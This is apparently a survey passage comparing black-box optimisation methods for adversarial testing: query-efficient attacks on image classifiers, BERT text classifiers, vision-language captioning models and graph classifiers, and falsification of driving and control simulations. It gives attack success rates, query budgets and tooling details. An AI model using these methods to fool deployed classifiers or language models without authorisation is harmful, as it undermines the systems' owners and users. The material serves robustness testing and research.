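Neither Bu and colleagues, who tested DFA, nor Ru and colleagues, who tested the additive BayesOpt attack, compared the two methods directly. Both papers tested GenAttack, a genetic algorithm that recombines and mutates a population of perturbations, so the methods can be compared indirectly for targeted attacks on ImageNet. In Bu and colleagues' tests, DFA averaged 12,740 queries and GenAttack 12,369. In Ru and colleagues' tests, GenAttack needed 4,711 queries to match the success rate that BayesOpt reached in 1,985. Taken at face value, these ratios imply that DFA needs about 2.4 times as many queries as BayesOpt.

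AutoZOOM also appears in both papers, and the same calculation with its figures gives a factor of 8.7. If the tests were comparable, the two estimates should agree, but they are far apart. The test conditions differed in many ways.

| | DFA test | BayesOpt test |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 100 | 50 |
| Target class | ranked eleventh by the network | random |
| Limit per pixel value | 10/255, or 0.039 | 0.05 |
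| Search grid | 100 × 100 × 3 | 48 × 48 × 3 |
| Perturbations | whole numbers for DFA, real numbers for GenAttack | real numbers |
| Success rate | 96% for DFA | 60% for BayesOpt |
| Query figure | average over successes | budget needed to reach 60% |

The differences in success rates and query measures are the biggest obstacle to comparing these results. An average over 96% of the pictures includes many hard ones, which can take tens of thousands of queries, while a budget that succeeds on 60% only has to be enough for the easier ones. DFA might therefore have solved 60% of its pictures with far fewer than 12,740 queries.

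The other differences partly offset each other. A random class is usually harder to reach than the eleventh most probable one, but a looser limit makes the attack easier. Rounding would probably make some of BayesOpt's successful attacks fail. Its limit of 0.05 equals 12.75 brightness steps, so a pixel changed by the full limit must be rounded down to a change of 12 steps or up to 13, which exceeds the limit. GenAttack lost 16% of its targeted successes to rounding in the DFA test, so DFA performed better than GenAttack despite their equal query counts.

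The comparison therefore supports Bayesian optimisation only weakly, and only for a tester who has about 2,000 queries and can accept many failures. With 10,000 queries or more, DFA has fooled Inception v3 on nearly every picture. The BayesOpt test on ImageNet stopped at 2,000 queries, so it does not show whether BayesOpt could match this with a larger query budget.

### Later tests of Bayesian optimisation

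*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on small budgets. It compares plain Bayesian optimisation with Square Attack and several gradient-estimation methods in untargeted attacks limited to 1,000 queries. It uses much larger samples, consisting of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images. Each table cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries for successful attacks.

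| Network | Bayesian optimisation | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 99.6%, 83 | 94.2%, 206 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 94.1%, 104 | 76.8%, 194 |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 98.2%, 102 | 97.8%, 95 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 86.7%, 170 | 71.0%, 188 |

Bayesian optimisation had the higher success rate on every network, though only barely on MobileNet-v2. There, its median was 61 queries, compared with 17 for Square Attack. The first 10 queries of each Bayesian search were random, which slows it down on easy pictures. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 20% to 26% of pictures, and Square Attack on 12% to 15%. These figures weaken the earlier case for random search on small budgets, which relied on results from different samples of pictures.

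The ImageNet results in the table come from a reduced search space. Without the reduction, Bayesian optimisation still succeeded on 89.2% of pictures with Inception v3 and 77.5% with ViT-B/16, a higher rate than Square Attack in both cases. Cheng and colleagues set the initial length scale of their Matérn kernel to $\sqrt d$, which also worked in the general studies of high-dimensional problems. They wrote their own efficient implementation of Bayesian optimisation but ran Square Attack from its official code, so the comparison may slightly favour Bayesian optimisation.

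Their main proposal, P-BO (prior-guided Bayesian optimisation), needs the weights of a surrogate model. It uses the surrogate's score $h'$ as the mean function of the Gaussian process, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. If $y'$ lists the surrogate's scores at past queries, the predicted mean becomes

$$\mu_n(z)=k_n(z)^\top K^{-1}(y-\lambda y')+\lambda h'(z).$$

The Gaussian process then only has to model the difference between the target and the weighted surrogate. A surrogate that resembles the target too little can be worse than using none. For example, if the two score functions are treated as vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.3, subtracting the whole surrogate leaves a squared length of 1.4, compared with 1 without a surrogate. A weight of 0.3 reduces the squared length to 0.91. P-BO estimates the weight and the kernel's settings by maximising the marginal likelihood.

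On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, P-BO succeeded on every picture, with a median of 11 queries. The first 10 queries were random, so the median attack succeeded on the first query the model chose. ImageNet classifiers resemble one another less, so the weight mattered more. On Inception v3, without reducing the search space, the success rate was 60.8% with the weight fixed at 1 and 91.4% with the fitted weight, which was slightly above plain Bayesian optimisation.

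Cheng and colleagues also attacked three vision-language models from 2023 that caption pictures. An attack succeeded if the caption no longer named the main object. On 120 pictures, with a limit of 16/255 and 1,000 queries, plain Bayesian optimisation succeeded 46% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks using estimated gradients succeeded 28% to 47% of the time, and P-BO, with a fourth captioning model as its surrogate, 91% to 97%. The attacks still used the log-likelihood of the object's name, a score that a user who sees only the caption would not have.

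### When the system returns only a label

Like any method that has to rank candidates, DFA can't use label-only feedback to guide its search until a perturbation succeeds. Every failed perturbation would have a loss of 1, so DFA would divide them arbitrarily into two good and three bad ones. Bu and colleagues left this case to future work. They note that knowing the probability of the predicted class would be enough for an untargeted search, which can try to reduce it.

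Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) applied Bayesian optimisation to label-only feedback in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, scoring each query −1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. They argue that the Gaussian process is still useful because its uncertainty is lower near past queries, so the search avoids perturbations close to those that have already failed.

The search runs on a grid of 5 to 18 cells per side and copies each cell's value to a whole block of pixels. The table compares it with Sign-OPT, which looks for the nearest class boundary. Both could make up to 1,000 queries, and each table entry gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks.

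| Target | Bayesian optimisation | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 67%, 46 | 10%, 660 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 44%, 72 | 8%, 706 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 78%, 34 | 16%, 667 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 70%, 76 | 32%, 679 |
| Digits, untargeted | 90%, 28 | 7%, 682 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 49%, 149 | 4%, 938 |
| Digits, targeted | 26%, 130 | 2%, 976 |

These are good results for a search that cannot rank its failures, but the Gaussian process may contribute little to them. Shukla and colleagues report that other acquisition functions worked equally well, including the posterior mean. When every past score is −1 and the model has fitted its constant mean to them, the posterior mean is −1 everywhere, so choosing the highest value amounts to choosing at random. The average query counts also suggest that the Gaussian process contributes little, because a search that learned from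 its failures should keep succeeding later in the budget. On ResNet-50, successful attacks took 46 queries on average, so fewer than one in ten can have taken 460 or more.

The shape of the perturbations affects how often the attack succeeds. In a test on ResNet-50 with a limit on the perturbations' total size, Shukla and colleagues' Bayesian optimisation succeeded on 67% of pictures when it built perturbations from smooth waves, and on 33% when it used random patterns. They also had Sign-OPT search among the smooth waves. At the loosest limit, this closed between 54% and 90% of its gap to Bayesian optimisation on the three ImageNet networks, but at the tightest limit it closed little or none of the gap on two of them. They did not test random search on the same blocks or waves, which would have shown directly what the model in Bayesian optimisation adds.

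Targeted attacks succeeded much less often without scores. On handwritten digits, with a limit of 0.3 and 1,000 queries, the BayesOpt attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases with scores, compared with 26% for Bayesian optimisation with only labels. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 87% and 49%, even though the label-only attack could change each pixel value by twice as much. The networks differed but had similar accuracy. Random patterns often make a network misclassify a picture, but much less often as a particular class.

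Boundary searches avoid the problem by turning labels into numbers. OPT, the predecessor of Sign-OPT, picks a direction and uses binary search to find how far the picture must move that way before its label changes. It can then rank directions by distance, and a classification-based or Bayesian search could do the same. But each distance takes many queries. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting range, so a budget of 1,000 queries would provide only about 100 distances. With 50,000 to 100,000 queries, the boundary methods came close to the success rate that Bayesian optimisation reached with 1,000.

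OPT and Sign-OPT were weak baselines by later standards, as their BlackboxBench results showed. RayS, from 2020, did much better in BlackboxBench and suits attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, but Shukla and colleagues did not include it in their tests with such limits. A large lead over Sign-OPT is therefore weak evidence of how Bayesian optimisation would rank among newer label-only attacks.

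## Results on text, graphs and simulated machines

Text and graphs don't allow the small changes that a search can make to a pixel. The search has to replace one word with another, or add or remove a connection in the graph. Simulated machines usually take fairly few numerical inputs, but a single query may take seconds or hours. Advocates of Bayesian optimisation expect it to do best on slow simulations.

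### Replacing words

*Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) used Bayesian optimisation to attack text classifiers. Each word in the original text has a list of permitted replacements, such as synonyms, and the method searches for a combination that changes the predicted class. In one example, replacing "fantastic" with "gorgeous" and "clean" with "unpolluted" changed a classifier's prediction for a restaurant review from positive to negative.

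Most earlier attacks rank the words by importance once, then replace them in that order and change each word at most once. For ten words with five options each, counting the original word, such a search chooses among 41 texts out of about 9.8 million. Bayesian optimisation can reach all of them, but it needs a kernel for inputs with no natural distance between them. Lee and colleagues use

$$k(w,w') = s^2\prod_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathbf 1[w_i\neq w_i']}{\beta_i}\right),$$

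where $\mathbf 1[w_i\neq w_i']$ is 1 if the two texts have different words at position $i$ and 0 otherwise. A small $\beta_i$ means that the word at that position matters a lot. With unit variance, two texts that differ only at a position with $\beta_i=0.5$ have a covariance of 0.14, compared with 0.90 if $\beta_i=10$. The search estimates these values from past queries, so its ranking of the words changes as it learns.

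The attack splits long texts into blocks and works on one block at a time. After it finds an adversarial text, it keeps searching for one with fewer changed words. The table gives success rates and the average number of queries, including those from failed attempts. In each row, both methods chose from the same replacement words and had the same query budget.

| Target | Rival | Rival's result | Bayesian optimisation |
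|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, BERT | PWWS (ranks words once) | 57.1%, 367 | 77.4%, 217 |
| News topics, BERT | TextFooler (ranks words once) | 84.7%, 346 | 96.0%, 154 |
| News topics, BERT | PSO (moves a population of texts) | 67.2%, 65,860 | 70.8%, 5,176 |
| Film reviews, BERT | PWWS | 97.6%, 1,672 | 99.6%, 449 |
| Film reviews, BERT | PSO | 100%, 113,343 | 100%, 352 |
| Enzyme sequences, LSTM | TextFooler | 83.8%, 619 | 99.8%, 285 |

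BERT is an early language model, and an LSTM is an older type of network for sequences. On the 262 news texts that both attacks solved, the Bayesian attack averaged 154 queries and PWWS 311, so the savings don't come from solving only easy texts. Finding an adversarial news text took 124 of the 217 queries, and the rest were used to reduce the number of changed words. A tester who needs only one failure could therefore save more queries by skipping that reduction.

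However, none of the attacks it was compared with was a plain random search over the same replacements, so the results don't show how much the Gaussian process contributes. Each new candidate in the Bayesian attack differs from the best text so far by one word. RACOS with its published settings would make similarly small changes, but it would choose the word differently.

RACOS could exclude bad texts as it does with binary variables, by fixing randomly chosen words to match the good text. Suppose the good review contains "gorgeous" and "unpolluted", while one bad review has "clean" instead of "unpolluted" and another has "tasty" instead of "gorgeous". Fixing both words excludes both bad reviews, and RACOS then changes one of the remaining words at random. It keeps the words that distinguish the good review from the bad ones, but it does not estimate which of the other words matter most.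 No published attack seems to use RACOS for word substitution, so there is no direct comparison.

Testers also run black-box searches over text to look for unsafe answers from large language models.

### Adding and removing connections

A graph classifier assigns a class to a whole network, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Wan, Kenlay and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation*, attacked such classifiers by flipping edges, which means adding an edge between two nodes or removing an existing one. For a graph of $n$ nodes, the attack could make up to $0.03n^2$ flips and 40 queries per permitted flip, with a cap of 20,000 queries. A graph with 30 nodes therefore allows 27 flips among 435 pairs of nodes, and 1,080 queries.

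The attack first turns each graph into a list of label counts. Every node starts with a label, such as its type of atom, and in each round it gets a new label that combines its own with those of its neighbours. For example, if three identical nodes are connected in a row, after one round the two end nodes share a label because each has one neighbour, and the middle node has a different label because it has two. Joining the ends makes a triangle in which all three nodes have the middle node's label, so the counts change from 2 and 1 to 0 and 3.

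A Bayesian linear regression then predicts the score from these counts and keeps most of its weights near zero. Like a Gaussian process, it estimates uncertainty, but its computing time grows only linearly with the number of queries. The search adds one flip at a time, each time keeping the flip that raises the score most. The table shows the percentage of graphs that two common types of network, GCN and GIN, still classified correctly after each attack.

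| Attack | Proteins, GCN | Collaborations, GCN | Proteins, GIN | Collaborations, GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 79.7 | 70.5 | 80.8 |
| Random search | 19.5 | 67.0 | 23.2 | 73.0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 14.9 | 58.6 | 15.5 | 72.3 |
| True gradients | 50.6 | 36.7 | 11.9 | 54.0 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 10.8 | 35.4 | 10.7 | 57.3 |

The Bayesian attack on GCN succeeded about 85% of the time on proteins and 56% on collaboration networks, compared with 73% and 16% for random search. On a third dataset, IMDB-M, it reduced GCN's accuracy only from 50.5% to 45.2%, while the gradient attack reduced it to 39.3%. True gradients can be a poor guide for these attacks because they measure the effect of a tiny change in an edge's strength, while the attack has to add or remove the whole edge.

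Part of the Bayesian attack's advantage comes from adding flips one at a time, whereas random search and the genetic algorithm always used the full number of permitted flips. When Wan and colleagues removed the regression but still added flips one at a time, the resulting random search had a very competitive final success rate on some tasks. The full method still needed fewer queries and fewer flips.

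In a more realistic test, the attack targeted a detector of false news on Twitter and could only add new accounts and their replies or retweets. It reduced the detector's effectiveness by about a third. Random search also did reasonably well, because the discussions were small enough for it to try most of the options.

RACOS can treat each pair of nodes as a binary variable, but its random starting points would flip too many pairs. In the 30-node graph, a uniformly random point flips about 217 pairs, eight times the limit. A tester would have to start from graphs with few flips and reject or penalise candidates that exceed the limit.

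### Falsification and its score

Falsification is the search for a simulated run in which a machine breaks a safety rule. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. A falsifying run may depend on a very unlikely event, so it proves that a failure is possible but not that it is likely.

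The usual score, robustness, measures how far a run stays from breaking the rule and is negative if the run breaks it. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 30 m apart, and the rule requires a gap of at least 5 m. The tester chooses the front car's constant braking rate, between 3 and 9 m/s². The rear car's controller reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². The robustness is the smallest gap during the run minus 5 m.

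| Front car's braking (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) | Score | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.0 | 19.0 | kept |
| 5 | 16.7 | 11.7 | kept |
| 6 | 10.0 | 5.0 | kept |
| 8 | 1.7 | −3.3 | broken |

Any rate above about 7.1 breaks the rule, so a uniformly random rate succeeds 32% of the time. Suppose the search has tried only the first three rates. A classification-based search might label a rate of 6 as good and sample only above 5.5, where a random rate succeeds 55% of the time. A Gaussian process can also use the size of the differences between scores. The score fell by about 7 metres for each extra unit of braking, which suggests that a rate of 7 would nearly break the rule and a higher one would break it.

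According to *D4+* (2025), a paper on adversarial driving manoeuvres, gradient methods cannot optimise robustness because it is neither convex nor smooth. The obstacle is the missing derivatives rather than the lack of convexity. Rules with several conditions are harder still to optimise, because the robustness score is usually the smallest of the conditions' margins. If one condition concerns road speed and another engine speed, the difference in units can hide progress on one of them.

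### Classification-based search on machines that switch modes

In *PDF* (short for "path-oriented, derivative-free"), Wang, Bu and colleagues (2021) built a falsifier on the RACOS framework. The falsifier tests hybrid automata, which are models that switch between modes with different equations, much as a car changes gear. It lists possible sequences of modes and, for each one, searches over the inputs, the starting state and the times of the switches.

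Its score adds up how far a run misses each condition of the sequence, and a score of zero means the run is a counterexample. If the conditions are $x\ge5$ and $y\le3$, a run with $x=4.2$ and $y=3.5$ scores $0.8+0.5=1.3$. The program chooses new runs much as RACOS does, but the number of variables it redraws within the box is configurable.

The main comparison covered 18 problems and included SOAR, a Bayesian optimiser that combines a Gaussian process for the whole space with local ones. Each run could use up to 10,000 simulations and 1,800 seconds. The table gives success rates, followed by the average numbers of simulations and seconds in successful runs. The last column gives the success rate of PDF without its two shortcuts, which skip unpromising sequences of modes and use the simulator to narrow down the switching times.

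| Problem | PDF | SOAR | PDF without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin control (IG-2) | 100%, 565, 2.6 s | 100%, 52, 359 s | 0% |
| Aircraft (Air-2) | 64%, 3,643, 3.6 s | 30%, 286, 1,346 s | 13% |
| Navigation, 16 modes (Nav-1) | 100%, 1,013, 0.5 s | 15%, 207, 400 s | 0% |
| Navigation, 225 modes (Nav-5) | 89%, 2,864, 2.1 s | 0% | 0% |
| Engine control (AFC-1a) | 100%, 2, 0.1 s | 95%, 159, 745 s | 82% |
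| Engine control (AFC-2c) | 96%, 1,310, 160 s | 40%, 152, 948 s | 5% |

PDF found counterexamples on all 18 problems and SOAR on 17. SOAR used the fewest simulations on average of any method on seven problems, but the averages leave out its failures, which were common on some of those seven.

The shortcuts explain much of PDF's lead. Without them, its success rate was lower than SOAR's on 14 of the 18 problems and higher on only two. This second comparison is unfair to PDF, which had to guess switching times that the other tools got from the simulator, so neither comparison measures the effect of the optimiser alone.

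A better test replaced the classification-based search with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts worse candidates, within the same program. Without the shortcuts, the classification-based version solved 21 of 28 problems and simulated annealing solved 16. On the 14 that both solved, the classification-based version used 26% fewer simulations on average. This is good evidence that classification helps beyond ordinary random changes, but little evidence about Bayesian optimisation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) continue the group's work on falsification in *CPS Falsification Based on Hybrid Automata Path Filtering and Dynamic Selection*.

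### The yearly falsification contest

ARCH-COMP, a yearly contest for tools that test and verify such systems, includes a falsification category. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* that eight tools took part in the latest edition, with ten runs per rule and up to 1,500 simulations per run. None of the tools uses an optimiser from the RACOS family.

The tool Ψ-TaLiRo has two methods based on Gaussian processes. ConBO-LS uses a form of Bayesian optimisation to test all the rules for one machine together. Part-X divides the input space into boxes and fits a local Gaussian process in each. The table compares both methods with uniform random search by the number of successful runs and the average number of simulations in those runs.

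| Rule | Random search | ConBO-LS | Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below speed 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10, 35 |
| Low engine speed keeps road speed below 50 for 8 s | 10, 251 | 9, 545 | 10, 212 |
| Gaps between five cars stay above 7.5 for 50 s | 7, 338 | 10, 232 | 9, 682 |
| Pacemaker keeps its pace count within limits | 8, 572 | 10, 201 | 10, 24 |

The third rule is a larger version of the braking example, in which the tester controls the throttle and brake of the first car and four others follow. ConBO-LS did better than random search on this rule but worse than random search on the second. Its figures understate its efficiency, because it had 1,500 simulations for all the rules for a machine combined, while random search had 1,500 for each rule. Part-X had up to 2,000.

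Entrants could choose how to describe the input signals, which may explain some of the differences in their results. With a fixed format, random search still never broke the speed limit, while Part-X broke it in all ten runs, after 31 simulations on average. ConBO-LS and Part-X show that two methods with the same kind of model can perform very differently.

FlexiFal is the entrant closest to classification-based search. It fits a decision tree to past scores and samples from the boxes where the tree predicts a violation. It found a violation of the five-car rule in every run but needed 1,100 simulations on average. Its developers adjusted the amount of initial data by trial and error, which makes its simulation counts hard to compare.

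Knowledge of the machine can matter more than the optimiser. GLLMPro gives a language model the rule, the names of the inputs and the scores of earlier simulations, then prompts it for new inputs. With the fixed format, the first simulation in each of its ten runs broke the speed limit. Full throttle and no braking is an obvious first guess from the names alone, but RACOS and a Gaussian process receive only unnamed numbers.

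### When each simulation is slow

On the insulin problem, the length of each simulation can change which optimiser is faster. PDF ran 565 simulations and took 2.6 seconds, while SOAR ran 52 and took 359 seconds. If every simulation took 0.7 seconds longer, the total times would be about equal, and beyond that SOAR would finish first. The break-even point may be lower, because PDF runs in C++ and SOAR runs in Matlab, which is slower.

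On the engine problems, each simulation in SOAR's toolbox took four to seven seconds, so the time limit allowed only a few hundred. SOAR succeeded in 40% to 95% of runs, depending on the problem, while simulated annealing in the same toolbox never exceeded 20%. This supports using Bayesian optimisation rather than a simple search when queries are slow. But Breach, a tool that tries the extreme corners of the input range first, had a higher success rate than SOAR on five of the six problems.

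*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) compared several black-box searches on self-driving software. The searches altered the path of one nearby vehicle in recorded traffic, and a simulator updated the laser-sensor data to match. The score rewarded collisions and departures from the path the human driver had taken. In 8.5% of the unaltered scenes, the software's planned path led to a collision within five seconds.

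| Search | Collisions | Queries per scene | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 28.5% | 75 | 0.06 |
| Genetic algorithm | 23.3% | 1,600 | 1.33 |
| Natural evolution strategies | 19.1% | 400 | 0.33 |
| Random search | 14.7% | 100 | 0.08 |
| Bandits | 14.6% | 100 | 0.08 |

Bayesian optimisation caused the most collisions with the fewest queries. Each query took about three seconds of GPU time under every method, so fitting the Gaussian process added no visible GPU time, although the figures may leave out CPU time. AdvSim attributes Bayesian optimisation's success to the small number of variables and to a non-smooth score, which makes gradients hard to estimate.

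The comparison did not include classification-based search, and the random search changed one fixed direction at a time instead of drawing whole scenarios. The test was also open-loop, meaning the software planned five seconds of driving and could not react afterwards. Some of the collisions might not happen if the software could replan.

When each simulation takes hours, even 75 queries may be too many. ARIsTEO, another tool in the ARCH-COMP contest, fits a fast approximation of the machine, searches it with simulated annealing, and runs the full simulation only to check the failures it finds. If the full simulation doesn't confirm a failure, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximation. Like Bayesian optimisation, this replaces slow queries with a model, but the model doesn't have to be a Gaussian process. A classification-based search could use the same approximation, and its need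 for thousands of queries would then matter much less. However, the approximation has to be accurate. On the second rule in the contest table, ARIsTEO found no failure in any of its ten runs, while uniform random search on the full simulation found one every time.

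## Computing cost and running many evaluations at once

Query counts leave out the time an optimiser takes to choose each candidate. This time can make up most of the run when the classifier is fast, but it hardly matters when each query runs a slow simulator. The length of a search also depends on how many queries the tester can run at once and how well the optimiser works while it waits for earlier results.

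### The cost of choosing a query

An exact Gaussian process stores a matrix of the covariances between every pair of the $n$ candidates queried so far. To calculate predictions, a program first factorises this matrix into two triangular matrices, which takes about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations. The table below assumes eight bytes per number and a processor that performs 100 billion operations per second.

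| Past queries | Memory for the covariances | Operations per factorisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3 MB | 2.7 million | 0.03 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | 8 MB | 330 million | 3 milliseconds |
| 10,000 | 800 MB | 330 billion | 3.3 seconds |

Ten times as many queries therefore make a factorisation take 1,000 times as long. A single 3.3-second factorisation would be tolerable, but estimating the length scales requires a new one for every setting the program tries. If it tries 50 settings after each query, the factorisations take 42 seconds in total over 1,000 queries and almost five days over 10,000. A classifier that takes 10 milliseconds per query would process all 10,000 in 100 seconds.

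Most of this computation is avoidable. With a fixed kernel, the program can extend the old factorisation by one row in about $n^2$ operations, so all the updates in a run of 10,000 queries take a few seconds. Ru and colleagues refit their kernel only every five queries, which would cut the five days to about one day.

Maximising the acquisition function requires additional computation. Calculating the uncertainty at one candidate takes about $n^2$ operations, so comparing 10,000 candidates takes 400 million operations after 200 queries and a trillion after 10,000. In a short run, this comparison and the search for kernel settings take far longer than a single factorisation.

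Drawing a RACOS box takes much less computation. Early in a search it takes about seven cuts, each of which compares only one coordinate of the points still in the box. Later in the search, the stored points share most of their values, so the program may have to try hundreds of coordinates before it finds one that separates them. But SRACOS always keeps the same number of points, so the computation per box does not grow with the length of the run.

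### When fewer queries save time

If queries run one after another, the elapsed time is

$$T = Q\,(t_{\text{eval}} + t_{\text{opt}}),$$

where $Q$ is the number of queries, $t_{\text{eval}}$ the time the system takes to evaluate a candidate, and $t_{\text{opt}}$ the average time the optimiser takes to choose one. Let $B$ stand for Bayesian optimisation and $R$ for RACOS. If Bayesian optimisation needs fewer queries but more time to choose each one, it finishes first when

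$$t_{\text{eval}} > \frac{Q_B\,t_B - Q_R\,t_R}{Q_R - Q_B}.$$

Suppose Bayesian optimisation needs 200 queries and takes one second to choose each, while RACOS needs 2,000 queries and takes one millisecond to choose each. Bayesian optimisation then finishes sooner if each evaluation takes more than 0.11 seconds.

| System under test | Bayesian optimisation | RACOS |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 10 milliseconds per query | 3.4 minutes | 22 seconds |
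| Simulation, 10 minutes per query | 33 hours | 14 days |

RACOS would be faster on the classifier even if it needed 90 times as many queries as Bayesian optimisation. On the simulation, Bayesian optimisation would be faster even if it saved only one query in 500. The exact size of the saving, assumed here to be tenfold, therefore matters little in either case, and a tester can often choose between the families from the evaluation time alone. The size of the saving matters more for evaluation times between these two. If Bayesian optimisation only halved the number of queries, the break-even evaluation time would rise from 0.11 seconds to about one second.

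The formula also gives the break-even of 0.7 seconds for PDF and SOAR on the insulin problem, but it accounts only for time. If a remote service charges for each query or blocks users who send too many, saving queries is worthwhile even when the service answers instantly.

### Batches and waiting workers

A tester with several processors can evaluate several candidates at once. In a synchronous search, the optimiser sends one candidate to each processor and waits for all the results before choosing the next batch. An asynchronous search gives each processor a new candidate as soon as it finishes the last one.

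Suppose ten workers receive nine jobs that take one second and one that takes five. With a synchronous batch, nine workers wait four seconds for the tenth, and the search has 10 results after five seconds. In an asynchronous search, the nine fast workers can each finish five one-second jobs in that time, so the search has 46 results. The advantage is smaller in the long run if one job in ten is slow, because the average job then takes 1.4 seconds and ten busy workers finish about 36 jobs every five seconds.

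*pySOT and POAP* (Eriksson, Bindel and Shoemaker, 2019) compared synchronous and asynchronous evaluation for optimisers that fit a model of the objective, including Bayesian optimisation. The advantage of asynchronous evaluation grew with the number of processors and with the variation in evaluation times. Both schemes came close to a linear speed-up with 4, 8 and 16 processors, so 16 processors made the search almost 16 times as fast.

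Running evaluations asynchronously has little benefit for an image classifier, because images of the same size take about the same time to evaluate. A graphics processor can also evaluate many images in a single pass, so synchronous batches are the natural choice. Simulations vary more in how long they take. For example, a driving simulation may end early if the car crashes.

Distributing the jobs also takes time. *rush* (Becker and Bischl, 2026) presents software that lets workers share results through a common database. With a single worker on the same machine as the database, registering a job with one input and one result took 0.34 milliseconds, and recording the result took 0.26. Together, these steps add about 6% to a 10-millisecond query and nothing noticeable to a simulation.

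### How ASRACOS handles late results

SRACOS adds one result at a time to its stored points, so it needs little change to run asynchronously. *Asynchronous classification based optimization* presents ASRACOS, an asynchronous version that evaluates several candidates at once. When a result arrives, the natural choice is to update the stored points as SRACOS does.

Suppose the best point has a loss of 0.6 when a worker starts evaluating a new candidate. Before it finishes, other workers find a point with a loss of 0.4. The candidate then turns out to have a loss of 0.5, which would have made it the best point earlier but now makes it count as bad. The search can still use it to limit the next box, because the measured loss is still accurate. Delay affects an estimated gradient more, because the gradient describes the slope at a point the search may already have left.

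Late results do cost some queries. With ten workers, nine other candidates are still in evaluation when the search finds a better point, and the search drew all nine around an older one. In the worst case, none of them helps. If a sequential search needs $g$ queries on average for each improvement, a search with $w$ workers then needs $g+w-1$, and its speed-up is

$$\frac{w\,g}{g+w-1}.$$

| Queries per improvement | Speed-up with 10 workers | Speed-up with 100 workers |
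|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.5 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 |

The estimate is pessimistic because some outdated candidates will still beat the new best point. It suggests that a nearly linear speed-up is realistic with a few workers, or late in a search when improvements are rare, but not with 100 workers in a short attack. It also applies to Square Attack and other random searches that build on their best candidate.

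*Asynchronous classification based optimization* reports an almost linear speed-up with good solutions on synthetic functions and on control tasks from OpenAI Gym. It also bounds the number of queries and shows that, under certain conditions, ASRACOS can do better than SRACOS with the same number of evaluations. This is surprising because ASRACOS chooses each candidate with less information. One possible reason is that delays slow the search's narrowing around its latest best point, which could help if that point is in the wrong region. This advantage isn't a reliable reason to run evaluations in parallel, since most of the benefit comes from finishing more of them per minute.

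### From distributed ZOOpt to Ray

The developers of RACOS also built a distributed version of ZOOpt. Evaluation servers, which run the user's objective function, register with a control server. A client program runs the search, gets a list of available servers from the control server and sends them candidates directly. *ZOOpt* tested this arrangement on the Ackley function, adding a million loop steps to each evaluation to imitate a slow objective. The search was limited to 100,000 evaluations and one hour, and it made good use of more than 100 processes on several machines.

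That test shows that the software can keep many processes busy, but it is an easy case for an asynchronous method. The added delay was the same for every candidate, so a synchronous batch would not have had to wait for slow jobs and might have done almost as well.

The client, written in Julia, is no longer maintained. ZOOpt's *ZOOclient* page directs users to Ray, an open-source framework for distributed computing. According to Ray's *ZOOptSearch* documentation, ASRACOS is the only ZOOpt algorithm available in Ray's tuning library. The user sets the budget and the number of workers, although the search may use fewer workers at first. Ray gets one candidate at a time from ZOOpt and returns each result separately, so no worker has to wait for a batch to finish.

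Ray's interface is designed for tuning, where a trial may last minutes. To use it for adversarial testing, a tester would write an objective function that builds the perturbed input, queries the system and returns the loss. According to a warning in Ray's code, ZOOpt versions up to 0.4.1 ignore user-supplied starting points. Testers who want to start from a known near-miss, or from striped patterns like those in Square Attack, therefore need a newer version.

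ZOOpt has a simpler parallel mode for a single computer, which starts several evaluation processes. ZOOpt's *Practical Parameter Settings and Fine-tuning Tricks* advises using fewer processes than the computer has cores, so that they don't compete for computing time. It also warns that fixing the random seed no longer makes a run reproducible, because the order of the results can change. Becker and Bischl note the same problem with asynchronous Bayesian optimisation. A tester can save the adversarial input and show the failure again, but cannot exactly repeat the search that found it. This matters more when a search finds nothing and the tester wants to report how thorough it was.

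### Spreading out Bayesian queries

If ten workers ran Bayesian optimisation in parallel with the same data and the same acquisition function, the Gaussian process would send them all to the same point. RACOS avoids this problem because it draws every candidate from a new random box, so the workers automatically receive different ones.

A common solution is to fill in a placeholder score for each candidate still being evaluated. In the earlier example with one variable and two observations, the upper confidence bound is highest at the right-hand edge, $z=1$, where it equals 2.20. When a worker starts evaluating that point, the program records the predicted score of 0.61 as if it were a real result. The uncertainty there drops to zero and the bound falls to 0.61. The highest bound is now 2.11, near $z=0.55$, so the next worker evaluates that point. When the real score arrives, it replaces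 the placeholder.

Filling in the predicted score leaves the mean unchanged and reduces only the uncertainty. Some programs instead fill in the best or worst score so far, a method called the constant liar. Using the worst score makes other workers search further from the pending point, while using the best makes them search closer to it. OpenBox's *Parallel and Distributed Evaluation* guide describes local penalisation, another way to spread out candidates.

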